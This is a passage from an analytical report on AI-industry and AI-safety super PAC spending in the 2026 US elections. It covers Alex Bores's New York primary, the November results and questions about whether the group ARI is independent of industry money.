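Carson had expected Leading the Future to outspend his side. He told NOTUS that Public First had $50 million and 85% of public sentiment, while its opponents had $100 million and 15%. But by November 6, super PACs that favour safeguards had spent $44.4 million on candidates, compared with $27.9 million by industry-aligned ones, according to Gage. The larger sum includes spending by groups outside Carson's network, such as Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include teachers' unions and AI industry employees.

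### The primary in New York's 12th district

The two sides spent more on Alex Bores's race than on any other. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, ran for a Manhattan seat in Congress. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to Rogelberg. Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary on June 23 with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

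Other counts differ. Stan put Public First's spending at about $15 million, and NPR put the total from AI and technology groups at more than $29 million. Part of the gap comes from groups outside the two main networks. For example, the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funded a super PAC for Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

By Rogelberg's figures, AI groups spent about $2.40 supporting Bores for every dollar they spent opposing him. But former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support Lasher. With his money included, the totals are nearly even, at $19 million for Bores and $18 million for Lasher or against Bores, not counting what the campaigns raised themselves.

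Bores lost the primary despite $19 million in spending on his side. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but the result doesn't prove that this caused his defeat, because Lasher was already the favourite. Each side's ads may have offset some of the effect of the other's, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without them.

Leading the Future also gained little in policy. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and told both companies behind the spending, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you." If the $8 million was meant to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, it did not do so, even though Bores lost.

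Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs also spend to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that it will target anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First promises to support those who do. By this standard, the campaign against Bores could succeed even if it changed no votes in Manhattan, as long as legislators elsewhere decided that an AI bill wasn't worth the trouble.

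Deterrence of this kind is hard to measure because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby, which had shown that it could match the industry's money. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the spending figures support his claim about the money.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it backed the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Press reports put the network's spending for Graham at $4.8 million, while the federal records in Gage's guide show $3.2 million. Leading the Future also lost in the 1st districts of Montana and North Carolina.

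Public First's Democratic candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill. Most of its Republican candidates lost. The table covers the 13 candidates Gage names when describing the two networks' results and leaves out the safe seats that make up most of Leading the Future's wins.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
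| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Party explains these results much better than AI money does. Among the 13, every Democrat won and every Republican lost except Ricketts, whom ARI PAC had also supported. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. Public First did better overall largely because more of its candidates in this group were Democrats, whose party flipped more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress that year (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

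Safe seats inflate win rates. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which used a similar strategy, claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. That count combines the two industries, so it is weaker evidence about AI money alone.

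AI mattered to voters by November. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and communities voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Earlier in the year, AI had ranked 29th among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey. The questions were different, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. People who voted against a data centre therefore did not necessarily support the testing rules that ARI wants.

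The groups that favour safeguards did not all support the same candidates either. Two super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against Husted, who had received $1,000 from ARI PAC in June. He lost. ARI PAC's gift was too small to matter, but it shows that lobbying that works with both parties can conflict with a campaign to punish politicians who take AI money.

### Whether ARI is independent of AI money

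Gastfriend's clearest public commitment on the subject is the promise, made jointly with Carson, that ARI takes no industry money. Outsiders can't fully check it, because ARI names only some of its donors. Even if ARI has kept the promise, it may still depend on wealthy individuals, including people who made their money in technology.

An Anthropic employee's donation to ARI PAC doesn't break the promise on an ordinary reading, because the money came from a person and went to the PAC rather than to ARI's own budget. But a ban on company money still allows donations from people who work at AI companies.

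The more serious charge concerns Public First Action, whose super PACs The Nation (2026) grouped with those tied to OpenAI and Meta in an article criticising AI money on every side. The article argued that each company claims to be "the good ones" while trying to influence elections. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, and its total had reached $40 million by November, according to Gage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to the allied PACs.

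Public First Action replies that the $20 million was for public education and could not pay for election spending. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* notes the same restriction, but also that the source of the allied super PACs' first $3.48 million was undisclosed. A restricted gift can still free other money for elections. If a group had planned to spend $10 million of its unrestricted money on education, the gift could cover that and leave the $10 million for elections. Whether this happened is unknown, because Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors. Leading the Future is more open about its funding, since its filings name its largest donors.

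None of this money is known to have gone to ARI, so the charge applies to ARI mainly because of Carson. He leads one organisation that says it refuses industry money and helps to lead another that accepts it. Even if the two keep separate accounts, their interests can't be entirely separate while he is a leader of both. A politician who hears from ARI about a bill may reasonably remember that Carson's other group can spend millions in the next election.

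ARI can answer that its policies would bind Anthropic too. A rule that stopped developers from deciding alone to release dangerous models, as Carson has suggested, would limit Anthropic as much as OpenAI. Industry critics reply that regulation protects large companies, which can afford to comply, from smaller rivals, but this criticism is weak when a rule applies only to the largest developers.
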